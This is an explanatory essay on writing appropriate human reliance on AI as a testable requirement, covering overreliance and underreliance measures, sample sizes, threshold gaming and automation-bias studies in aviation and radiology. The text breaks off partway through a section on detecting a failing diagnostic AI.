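# Can appropriate human reliance on AI be written as a testable system requirement?

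## What reliance is, and what makes a requirement testable

Appropriate reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting an AI system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People often fail at both. A radiologist may overrule a correct reading of an X-ray, then sign off an incorrect one because the software displayed high confidence. Engineers usually build a property into a product by writing a requirement, which states what must be true of the finished system, and testing whether the system meets it. They do this routinely for braking distance and battery life. It is less clear whether they can do it for how people use an AI system's advice, or who is responsible for the harm when users over-trust a system that passed.

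### Trust and reliance

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whereas trust is an attitude. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much later work builds on, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their account, trust guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more work than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on a system.

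Trustworthiness is a property of the system, not the user. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, point out that even a very trustworthy model will not win everyone's trust, and that people often trust a model that does not deserve it. Making users more suspicious is a poor remedy, they explain, because it makes them less likely to follow right advice as well as wrong advice. Users need a way to recognise the particular cases in which they should not rely on the system.

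Users who say on a questionnaire that they are wary of a tool may still accept its mistakes, so a test of reliance has to observe what they do.

### Four possible outcomes

An AI output is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

A hypothetical AI tool labels each X-ray image as showing a fracture or not. A tester runs it on 1,000 images whose correct labels are known, and it mislabels 50. Its users accept 15 of the 50 wrong labels and reject 95 of the 950 right ones.

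| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right (950 images) | 855, appropriate reliance | 95, underreliance |
| Tool is wrong (50 images) | 15, overreliance | 35, appropriate reliance |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that users accept, here 15 of 50, or 30%. The underreliance rate is the share of correct outputs that users reject, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Because the question has only two answers, a user who rejects a wrong output ends up with the right answer, so users and tool together are right on 855 + 35 = 890 images. The tool alone is right on 950, because users corrected 35 of its errors but introduced 95 of their own.

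Neither rate means much without the other. Users who always chose the opposite of the tool's answer would have an overreliance rate of zero and would be right on only 50 images. Users who accepted everything would have an overreliance rate of 100% and would be right on 950, more than the careful group. If the tool is right with frequency *p*, the overreliance rate is *o* and the underreliance rate is *u*, the joint accuracy on a yes-or-no question is *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*). This exceeds *p* only when (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*) is larger than *pu*. With the numbers above, users would improve on the tool only if they rejected fewer than 35 of its 950 right answers, about 3.7%. This limit shrinks as the tool gets more accurate.

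How often users agree with the system doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately. The users in the example agree with it on 870 images, but a second group could reach the same 870 by accepting all 50 wrong answers and 820 right ones, and would then be right on only 820. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, makes the same objection to using agreement as a measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two other common measures, the switch fraction (how often people drop their first answer for the AI's) and the weight of advice (how far they move a numerical estimate towards the AI's). Both describe how strongly advice sways people, but on their own they don't show whether people should have been swayed.

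The two kinds of failure are older than modern AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect "disuse", and they traced much disuse to false alarms. Lee and See treat both as forms of inappropriate reliance that depend partly on how well trust matches what the automation can do. Their examples of misuse include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. In an example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit.

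Automation bias is the human tendency to follow automated output without checking it enough. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice, or to miss something because the system did not flag it. It is one possible cause of overreliance, and experimenters have looked for it in doctors, among others. Missed findings complicate counting overreliance. If a tool only marks suspicious spots, a tester has to decide beforehand whether the absence of a mark is an output that the user can wrongly accept.

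Definitions of appropriate reliance also vary. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, Lee and See never defined the term, although it is in their subtitle. One widely used scheme, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts, counts overreliance only when the user was right before seeing the advice, the AI was wrong, and the user switched. Suppose the X-ray readers had first judged the 50 troublesome images alone and got 40 right, then kept their 10 wrong answers because the tool agreed with them, and switched from right to wrong on 5 others. They would still have accepted 15 wrong answers out of 50, or 30%. By the narrower definition, they over-relied on 5 of the 40 images they had first got right, or 12.5%. If the limit were 20%, they would pass under the narrower definition but fail if every accepted wrong answer counted.

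The narrower count covers only the harm the advice caused, while the broader one also includes errors the user would have made anyway and that a better tool might have corrected. A requirement can use either, provided its author says which.

All of this assumes that somebody knows which outputs are wrong. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied this assumption in situations where it fails. In their example, a hiker at a fork in the trail asks an AI tool for advice. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, and the hiker takes it, finds no shelter from a storm, slips and is injured. The recommendation was right about distance, but distance was only part of the decision, so it is hard to say whether relying on it was appropriate. This objection applies to a tool that advises whether to operate, because a tester may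 have no agreed list of wrong outputs to count. It doesn't apply to the fracture question, which a later scan can settle.

### What makes a requirement testable

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), international standard 29148 and the main reference for requirements engineering, defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need, with its constraints and conditions, in a "very specific, precise and unambiguous manner". The *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023) from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, states that a functional requirement is incomplete unless it covers "what", "how well" and "under what conditions". A requirement is verifiable if its wording allows someone to confirm, to the satisfaction of whoever approves the system, that the system meets it. The practical test in *Qualities of Good Requirements*, a checklist for software teams,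 is whether one can state a clear pass or fail criterion and check it by inspection, analysis, demonstration or test.

A coffee maker's brewing temperature is easy to write as a testable requirement. In *System Requirements Definition*, Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan define the "warm" setting as 96°C, plus or minus 2°C, which anyone can check with a thermometer. They also advise engineers to decide on the success criteria and the verification method while writing the requirement, because this exposes bad wording early.

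A requirement about people needs a little more than one about coffee. It should name the property to be measured, the population of users, the conditions of use, the threshold and the test method. "Users shall trust the system appropriately" has none of these:

- The property is trust, an attitude, with no indication of which behaviour would reveal it.
- "Users" could mean senior radiologists or students in their first week.
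- There are no conditions, such as the kind of image, the time per image or how often the tool errs.
- "Appropriately" is not a threshold. The summary sheet of INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023) has "appropriate" on its list of vague adjectives to avoid.
- Nobody reading the sentence could tell what test to run.

A testable version might read: "Radiologists with at least two years of practice, reading at their usual pace with the tool's answer on screen, shall accept no more than 10% of the tool's wrong answers in a session of 1,000 images that includes 50 wrong-advice trials." A wrong-advice trial is a test case in which the tester knows the AI output is wrong. The readers in the example accepted 30%, so they would fail. INCOSE wants each requirement to state a single thing, so a second sentence should set a limit on underreliance. Without that limit, readers could pass by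 ignoring the tool. The number of readers and images needed to estimate the true rate reliably is a statistical question.

Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, holds that a specification for an AI consists of measures, acceptable values for them and information about the context of use, and that deciding whether the AI satisfies it takes judgement rather than a simple yes or no. He compares two uses of an AI that finds stop signs. In one, people vet the images it picks out, and it does little harm if more than half of them contain no stop sign. In a self-driving car, the same error rate would cause constant needless braking. This is a good argument against copying a threshold from one use to another, but a weaker one against thresholds in general, since an authority can set a number for one stated use and hold a system to it. Someone still has to defend the number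 and decide what happens when a system narrowly misses it.

### Four kinds of requirement

Requirements that aim at appropriate reliance can apply at four different points. The examples below again concern the hypothetical X-ray tool.

| Kind | Example | What a tester examines |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The hospital shall train each reader for two hours before first use. | Training records |
| System behaviour | The tool shall give no answer when its stated confidence is below 80%. | The tool's output, without any users |
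| User behaviour | Readers shall accept no more than 10% of the tool's wrong answers. | Readers' decisions on wrong-advice trials |
| Joint outcome | Readers using the tool shall be right on at least 950 of 1,000 images. | Final diagnoses |

A process requirement is the easiest to check but the least closely tied to patient outcomes, since a reader can complete the training and learn nothing from it. A joint-outcome requirement measures the result that matters most, but a failure does not reveal its cause. The readers in the example reach 890 and fail, and that figure alone does not show that underreliance caused most of the shortfall. The assessment also depends on the comparison used. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* covers some studies that compare people with AI to people without it. If the same readers managed 860 unaided, the tool helped them, even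 though they did worse than the tool alone.

Engineers disagree about whether requirements on user behaviour are proper system requirements. INCOSE considers "The user shall be able to..." the wrong form because its subject is the user, not the system. It recommends working out what the system must do so that users can perform the task, and requiring that instead. But *Writing Good Requirements*, a guideline for software teams, gives the example of an order entry clerk who "shall be able to complete 10 customer orders in less than two hours". The ISO/IEC/IEEE definitions can accommodate such a requirement, since an operator, combined with knowledge, skills and procedures, can count as an element of the system. SWEBOK's *Software Requirements*, part of a standard guide to software engineering, gives the similar example of a call centre's throughput, which depends on the equipment and the operators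 together.

So the disagreement is largely about where the system ends, and that affects who is responsible. If the system is only the software, its provider (the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market) can answer for all of it, and readers' behaviour is an assumption about the outside world. If the system also includes trained readers, their behaviour is part of it, but the deployer (the organisation that uses the tool in its work), not the provider, hires them and sets their hours.

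Berry takes the formula *D*, *S* ⊢ *R* from earlier work on requirements. It means that assumptions about the world (*D*) and the specified behaviour of the system (*S*) together guarantee what the stakeholders want (*R*). For the X-ray tool, *R* might be 950 correct diagnoses in 1,000, *S* the tool's accuracy and its warnings, and *D* the assumption that readers heed the warnings and otherwise leave correct answers alone. If readers don't do this, *D* is false, and *R* can fail even though the tool meets *S*. A user-behaviour requirement makes part of *D* something that a tester checks.

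However, *D* varies. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. In another experiment they cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. Parasuraman and Riley concluded that large differences between individuals, and interactions among trust, workload and risk, make it hard to predict whether people will use automation. An overreliance rate therefore applies to a particular combination of tool, users, task and workplace. If a hospital halves the time its radiologists have for each image, software that met the requirement before may now fail it, even though the software hasn't changed.

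## A numerical limit on overreliance

A full requirement for the hypothetical X-ray tool might read: "Radiographers who have completed the tool's training course, reading wrist X-rays at their usual pace with the tool's label on screen, shall accept at most 10% of its wrong labels. An independent tester shall show this with 95% confidence, using X-rays for which a later scan has established the correct label." Radiographers take X-rays, and in some hospitals they also read them.

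The readers in the earlier example, who accepted 30% of the wrong labels, would fail the 10% limit. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a much higher rate among real participants, who received AI advice based on several kinds of data. They overrode only 40.0% of the wrong advice when it came without explanations and 37.7% when it came with them, so they accepted about 60% of it. That is far above the limit, although the participants weren't trained radiographers using this tool.

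### Readers who reject everything

Readers who reject every label would meet this requirement but be right on only 50 of 1,000 images. Tests of AI systems can have a similar flaw. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an evaluation in which AI agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks.

The requirement therefore needs a second limit, on underreliance. How strict this limit should be depends partly on the tool's accuracy. If readers accept 10% of the 50 wrong labels, they correct the other 45. They do better than the tool alone only if they reject fewer than 45 of its 950 right labels, about 4.7%. With a limit of 4%, a group that only just met both limits would be right on 957 images, seven more than the tool. If a new version of the tool were right on 990 images, the same readers would correct nine of its ten errors, and would have to reject fewer than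 nine right labels, or 0.9%, to do better than the tool alone. The 4% limit would then be too loose.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), a proposal for checking reliance at work, suggests that a single measure of both failures would be ideal, but that researchers still need to find out how to apply one in practice. A single score can mislead because people can raise it just by following the AI more often, provided the AI is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the experimenters caution that this doesn't mean explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

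### Answers before and after advice

A user can agree with a wrong label without having been influenced by it. In the earlier example, the readers first judged the 50 mislabeled images without the tool and got 10 wrong. Because the question is yes-or-no, those 10 answers match the tool's. Even if the readers had never switched the tool on, they would have "accepted" 20% of its wrong labels and failed the 10% limit. To pass, they would have to make fewer mistakes on these images when shown a wrong label than when shown none. Anyone setting the threshold should therefore find out how often readers get the same images wrong unaided.

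Agreement can be misleading in real medical data too. Campagner et al. (2026) examined four sets of medical decisions, including X-ray readings, and found that people and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases. The AI's influence on decision quality varied considerably, in ways the agreement scores did not reflect.

Schemmer and colleagues, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), proposed two measures that use the person's answer both before and after the advice. As *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* sets out, they count only cases in which either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both:

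- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = wrong first answers that the user changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the user was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = right first answers that the user kept despite the AI's wrong answer ÷ all cases in which the user was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Someone who always recognised good and bad advice would score 100% on both. Suppose the X-ray readers get 860 of the 1,000 images right on their own, and then see the tool's labels:

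| | Readers' first answer | After seeing the label |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right (950 images) | 820 right, 130 wrong | They correct 35 of the 130 and keep 95 wrong answers |
| Tool wrong (50 images) | 40 right, 10 wrong | They keep 35 of the 40 and switch to the wrong answer on 5 |

Their RAIR is 35 ÷ 130, or 27%, and their RSR is 35 ÷ 40, or 87.5%. They resist bad advice fairly well but ignore nearly three quarters of the good advice that could have corrected them. Overall, the tool fixes 35 answers and spoils 5, which raises their number of correct answers from 860 to 890.

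A requirement would need a minimum for each measure, because readers who never change their minds have an RSR of 100% and an RAIR of zero. The two can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to an RAIR between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than explanations based on the features of the case, and an RSR between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong.

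The drawback is that the user has to answer before seeing the advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real decisions don't include this step, and that people may anchor on their first answer. The requirement above describes readers who see the label along with the image. If the tester hides the label until they have answered, the result applies to a different way of working, and readers may look more resistant to bad advice than they are in the hospital. A tester could instead give the same images to a comparable group without the tool. That would show how often readers make these mistakes unaided, but not which answers the tool changed.

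### Relying too much and judging badly

Readers may follow a tool too often or too seldom, or they may follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong images. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the losses from these two problems by comparing real users with two imaginary ones. The first has the same information as the real users and makes the best possible use of it. The second uses it equally well but has to follow the AI as often as the real users do. The difference in performance between the two imaginary users is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The real users' remaining shortfall comes from failing to tell good advice from bad.

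To apply this idea to the X-ray tool, suppose that a perfectly rational reader, seeing only what the real readers see, could pick out 60 suspicious labels that include all 50 wrong ones:

| | Labels rejected | Images right |
|---|---|---|
| Rational reader | 60 | 990 |
| Rational reader who must reject as many labels as the real readers | 130 | 920 |
| Real readers | 130 | 890 |

The real readers fall 100 images short of the best possible result. They lose 70 because they reject too many labels and 30 because they reject the wrong ones. Persuading them to follow the tool more often could recover at most 70 images. To recover the other 30, they would have to get better at recognising the tool's mistakes.

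When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone, reliance loss was only a small part of the total loss. Getting those people to follow the AI more or less often would have helped little. The method is hard to use as a pass-or-fail test because it requires working out how well a perfectly rational reader would do, which takes a model of how much can be learned from the available information. It is probably more useful for finding out why a group failed than for deciding whether it passed.

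### How many trials a test needs

A limit of 10% applies to the true rate, the share of wrong labels that trained radiographers would accept over a very long run, but a tester sees only a sample. If the tester shows each group 50 wrong labels and passes any group that accepts five or fewer (10% of the sample), a group with a true rate of 15% would pass about 22% of the time.

To claim 95% confidence, the tester needs a test that a group whose true rate of accepting wrong labels is exactly 10% would pass no more than 5% of the time. If the trials are independent, the chance that this group rejects *n* wrong labels in a row is 0.9ⁿ. This is 5.2% for 28 trials and 4.7% for 29. So 29 wrong-label trials with no acceptances are enough to support the claim that the rate is below 10%.

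This is the shortest test that works, but it also fails many good groups. Readers with a true rate of 5%, half the limit, have only a 23% chance of getting through 29 trials without accepting a wrong label. A fairer test would pass them 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. The standard approximation for the number of trials is:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95)) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 183

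Here 1.645 is the z-value for 95% confidence and 0.842 is the z-value for 80% power. With 183 trials, the group passes if it accepts no more than 11 wrong labels, or 6%. This pass mark must be well below the limit in the requirement to allow for chance variation in the sample.

The trials also have to be independent, and they rarely are. Some people accept more wrong labels than others, so 12 answers from one person give less information than one answer from each of 12 people. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different people) to 1 (all the same). If each person does *m* trials and the correlation is *ρ*, the tester multiplies the required number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 12 trials per person and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 3.2, which raises 183 trials to about 590, or 49 people.

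More trials per person would help only a little. With 50 wrong labels each, the test would still need 40 people, and with any number of labels it would need at least 37. Also, if all 49 people see the same 12 wrong labels, the test measures only how they handle those 12 mistakes, which may be easier to spot than the tool's other mistakes.

The number of wrong labels needed also depends on how overreliance is defined. If the requirement covers only wrong labels on images that readers first judged correctly, 40 of every 50 wrong labels in the example qualify. The tester would then need about 229 wrong labels to get 183 that qualify, even with independent trials.

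### Making the tool wrong more often

A tool that is right 95% of the time doesn't supply wrong labels quickly:

| Test | Wrong labels needed | Images needed at a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent trials, no acceptances allowed | 29 | 580 |
| Independent trials, 80% power if the true rate is 5% | 183 | 3,660 |
| The same with 12 wrong labels per person and a correlation of 0.2 | about 590 | about 11,800 |

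In the last test, each of the 49 people reads 240 images. A more accurate tool would require a longer test. If the tool were wrong only 1% of the time, each person would have to read 1,200 images.

The tester could save time by adding wrong labels. With 12 wrong labels among 40 images, each person has a sixth as much to read, but the tool is wrong 30% of the time, and the readers may notice. A simple model in Liao's *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, a lecture on research into human-AI interaction, helps to explain why this matters. A user compares the estimated chance that the AI is right, *P*ₘ, with the estimated chance of being right alone, *P*ₕ. If a correct decision brings a reward *R* and a wrong one a loss *L*, the expected value of relying on the AI is *P*ₘ*R* − (1 − *P*ₘ)*L*, and that of not relying on it is *P*ₕ*R* − (1 − *P*ₕ)*L*. The rewards and losses are the same either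 way, so the user should rely on the AI whenever *P*ₘ is greater than *P*ₕ, and every mistake the user notices lowers *P*ₘ.

Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dunning and colleagues, in which people tended to over-rely on highly skilled AI agents and under-rely on less skilled ones. Readers who accept 20% of wrong labels in the hospital, where mistakes are rare, might therefore accept only 8% in a test with many mistakes. They would pass the test but fail the requirement in their daily work. The test might also overstate their underreliance, because suspicious readers reject more correct labels.

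Telling the readers that the tool is normally 95% accurate may not solve this. Liao describes a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues in which a model's stated accuracy affected how much people relied on it, but less so once they had seen how it actually performed. Keeping the error rate close to normal is safer, though it makes the test longer. A hospital could also plant a few errors in real work, so that the overall rate hardly changes.

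### Different formulas, different verdicts

The provider and the tester also have to agree on a formula, and researchers haven't settled on one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, published in April 2026, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions. Of these, 13 reported overreliance, 8 underreliance, 10 RAIR and 9 RSR. The review concludes that there is "limited consensus" on common measures.

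Researchers classify the same event differently. Suppose a reader's first answer is wrong, the tool gives the same wrong answer, and the reader keeps it. In the traditional approach, this is overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues don't count it at all, because the advice changed nothing. Cabitza and colleagues, who consider whether the AI's influence helps or harms decisions, call it "detrimental reliance".

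The formulas can differ even when the name is the same. In one part of the review, overreliance means following any wrong advice. The formula in its appendix counts only right answers that users changed to wrong ones because of the AI, and divides them by all the cases in which the user and the AI disagreed at first. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, lists three more tests for excessive reliance, which compare acceptance rates with each other or with the system's accuracy. The X-ray readers do very differently depending on the choice:

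| Measure of overreliance | Readers' result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted, out of all wrong labels | 15 of 50 = 30% | Fails a 10% limit |
| Switches to a wrong label, out of wrong labels on images first judged correctly | 5 of 40 = 12.5% | Fails a 10% limit |
| Switches to a wrong label, out of all first disagreements | 5 of 170 = 2.9% | Passes a 10% limit |
| Is the acceptance rate higher than the tool's accuracy? | 87% against 95% | Not excessive |
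| Do readers accept wrong labels more often than right ones? | 30% against 90% | Not excessive |
| Do they switch to wrong labels more often than to right ones? | 12.5% against 27% | Not excessive |

The third formula is a poor choice for a requirement. Its denominator includes the 130 cases in which the readers were wrong and the tool was right, so less skilled readers can get a lower score without resisting bad advice any better. The last three tests are also easy to pass. Readers could accept 89% of wrong labels and 90% of right ones and still pass all but perhaps the last. If a requirement specifies only "overreliance below 10%", the provider can choose whichever calculation gives the lowest figure.

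It would also be hard to base the threshold on existing experiments. In 20 of the 22, the participants were crowd workers or other laypeople, and 7 used a simulated AI. Their results show that overreliance is common, but a hospital would have to measure what rate trained radiographers can achieve.

### Work without a single right answer

So far, the tool has given one of two labels and the reader has accepted or rejected it. If the tool drafted a report instead, the reader might keep two paragraphs, rewrite a third and take an idea from a fourth. Liao argues that reliance is then no longer a yes-or-no decision, and that people may not agree on which outputs are good. In her example, a job applicant asks a language model for a cover letter. The applicant wants it to be persuasive, the employer wants it to be truthful, and rival applicants care about fairness. There may be no correct way to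 settle these differences, in which case a tester would have no agreed list of bad outputs to count.

In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of their work people hand over to AI. They recorded programmers' screens, keystrokes and clicks, and used a language model to turn each recording into a list of steps. For each step done with AI help, another model estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without it. If the real session had *n* steps and the estimated session without AI had *m*, the offloading score is (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*, the share of steps that the AI saved. In one session, a programmer accepted a set of AI edits that made a web page fit on a phone screen. The model estimated that a person would have needed nine steps to do this without AI, so the saving for that step was 89%. The whole session scored 0.53.

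In the experiment, 40 freelance programmers built small web applications with whatever AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more when they are rushed, so a good measure should give the one-hour group higher scores. That group did score higher, averaging 0.451 against 0.308. Neither the share of AI-written code in the final program nor the programmers' own ratings of their mental effort clearly differed between the groups. Twenty of the programmers also rated some of the imagined steps from their own sessions, and found over 85% at least moderately plausible.

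A high offloading score isn't necessarily bad, so a limit has to be tied to some harm. Padmakumar and colleagues chose loss of understanding. After the task, the programmers answered ten questions about how their own program worked, and a language model graded each answer from 0 to 1 by checking it against the code. The researchers set the minimum for adequate understanding at an average of 0.33, the grade for a "partially correct" answer. Overreliance would then be any offloading score high enough to push the average below 0.33.

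However, the score barely predicted recall. The correlation was −0.145, so differences in offloading accounted for about 2% of the variation in recall. With only 40 people, a correlation this small could easily be due to chance. The researchers then left out the 30% of participants who had offloaded a lot and still understood their programs well. Among the remaining participants, on whom they based the limit, the correlation was −0.440, or about 19% of the variation.

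This is weak support for a pass mark. The researchers chose which group to leave out by looking at the results, and removing people who don't fit a trend is bound to make the trend look stronger. They had a plausible reason to treat the group separately, since several members had used the AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with it. But a tester who sees only a new user's score can't tell whether that user is learning or has stopped paying attention. One member of the group scored 0.65 and still understood the program well enough. The researchers offer the 0.33 cut-off as an illustration, and they warn on their *Offloading Score* project page that the score is "not meant to decide whether reliance is bad".

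If understanding is what matters, a requirement could set a minimum level of it. For example, programmers might have to answer at least seven of ten questions about their code correctly before it goes into use, but could use AI as much as they liked. For an AI-drafted X-ray report, a tester could insert a plainly false statement, such as a fracture in the wrong wrist, and count how many readers leave it in. Readers' handling of that sentence can be marked right or wrong, but it reveals little about how they treat the rest of the report.

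### Thresholds as boxes to tick

If a product can be sold only when it meets a numerical limit, its provider has a reason to aim at the number. The provider could recruit unusually careful readers, test them on wrong labels that are easy to spot, or repeat the test until they pass. If a group with a true rate of exactly 10% has a 5% chance of passing one test, it has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests. The hospital might then file the certificate and never check again, even if it later halves the time readers have for each image.

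Thresholds can also spread to uses for which nobody justified them. Caban gives an example from a related problem, measuring whether the people or AI models that grade an AI system agree with each other. Many researchers use a scale from behavioural science to describe this agreement as "fair", "moderate" or "substantial". Caban argues that the scale has no special authority for AI graders and that treating it as a pass mark is a mistake. People could similarly take a 10% limit on overreliance from one X-ray tool and apply it to every product that gives advice.

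Without a threshold, people can describe almost any result as good enough. Caban cites a study that reported an agreement score of 0.585 and called it "decent", although the creator of that measure sets the minimum at 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Caban proposes minimums that rise with the consequences: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 when people use the scores to decide whether a system can go into use. Limits on overreliance could also be stricter when the consequences are more serious. A tool whose labels a second reader always checks could have a looser limit than one whose labels go straight to a surgeon.

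Some of the gaming is also preventable. An independent tester can choose the readers and the wrong labels, and set the number of attempts in advance. The hospital can repeat the test when the software, the staff or the workload changes. Publishing the counts would help too, because a hospital can learn more from "35 of 588 wrong labels accepted, by 49 readers" than from "passed".

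## Doctors given wrong AI advice

Psychologists tested people with deliberately wrong automated advice long before doctors worked with AI. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft, half of them with a computer that prompted them to act. The experimenters told this half that the computer was highly reliable but not infallible, and that the gauges were always right. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), these students followed about 65% of the prompts that contradicted the gauges, which are called errors of commission. They also made errors of omission, missing 41% of the events that the gauges showed but the computer didn't prompt them about. Students without the computer missed 3% of the same events.

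The students with the computer still did better overall. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on this research, Skitka says they averaged 88.67 correct responses to 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the students without it. The computer was right about 88 events, and its help with those outweighed the harm it did on the other 12. This system would meet a joint-outcome requirement that people do at least as well with the computer as without it, but it would fail a 50% limit on overreliance. The overreliance rate is 53% if the silences count as wrong outputs and 65% if they don't.

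In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. The students' errors did not change significantly when they were told that they must verify every prompt, when the word "Verify" was displayed, or when a second crew member was added. Students taught about the two kinds of error obeyed 2.59 of six wrong prompts on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. If a process requirement is only that "users shall be instructed to check the output", meeting it in full could therefore achieve very little.

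### The same tool with different readers

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the experiment.

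| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The underreliance rate was between 18% and 20% in all three groups, so experience made little difference to how often readers rejected good advice. More experienced readers coped much better with bad advice, but their overreliance is harder to measure. BI-RADS has more than two categories, so a reader can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category. The table therefore gives only an upper limit on overreliance, about 80% for the inexperienced readers and 55% for the very experienced.

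Suppose readers had been required to classify at least 40% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. With the same software and images, the very experienced group would have passed and the other two groups would have failed. All 27 readers together averaged about 27% and would also have failed, but a provider could raise that average by recruiting more senior readers. The requirement would therefore need a separate result for each group that will use the tool, or the provider would have to restrict the tool to very experienced radiologists. Even that group's true accuracy could be below 40%, because it had only five readers and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 34% to 57%.

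The result also depends on what counts as a correct answer. *Automation Bias in Mammography* required the correct category. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, grouped categories 4 and 5 together as malignant and separately scored the trainees' recommendations for managing the patient. If wrong advice moves a reader from a correct 5 to a 4, only the first method counts it as an error. A requirement meant to protect patients should probably score the management decision, since it determines the care they receive.

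Dratsch and colleagues compared readings made with right and wrong AI suggestions, so their figures don't show how many of the 12 mammograms the readers would have misjudged without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists each read 20 brain scans with and without AI software that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software and 7 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

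Inexperienced readers saw something suspicious in 23 of the 30 readings with the software. They had already done so in 11 without it, so the false alarms added 12.

False alarms are errors of commission, so a test that used only false alarms would not show how doctors respond to errors of omission, such as when the AI misses a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment that included such errors. The median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time.

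### Noticing that a tool has stopped working

In these experiments, the tool's quality stayed roughly constant. But a tool can start to fail after months of working well, for example because of a software fault or a change in the patients it is used on, and hospitals often count on doctors to notice.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants, whom they call physicians, although 18 were medical students in their final year. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then edited its recommendations so that it got worse with every block of ten sounds:

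| Block | AI accuracy | AI errors | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81.45%, lower than the AI |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | Higher than the AI, lower than unaided |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | Higher than the AI, lower than unaided |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 58.33%, higher than the AI, lower than unaided |

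In the last block the researchers added another clue. The picture of the sound wave on screen came from a different recording than the sound in the headphones.

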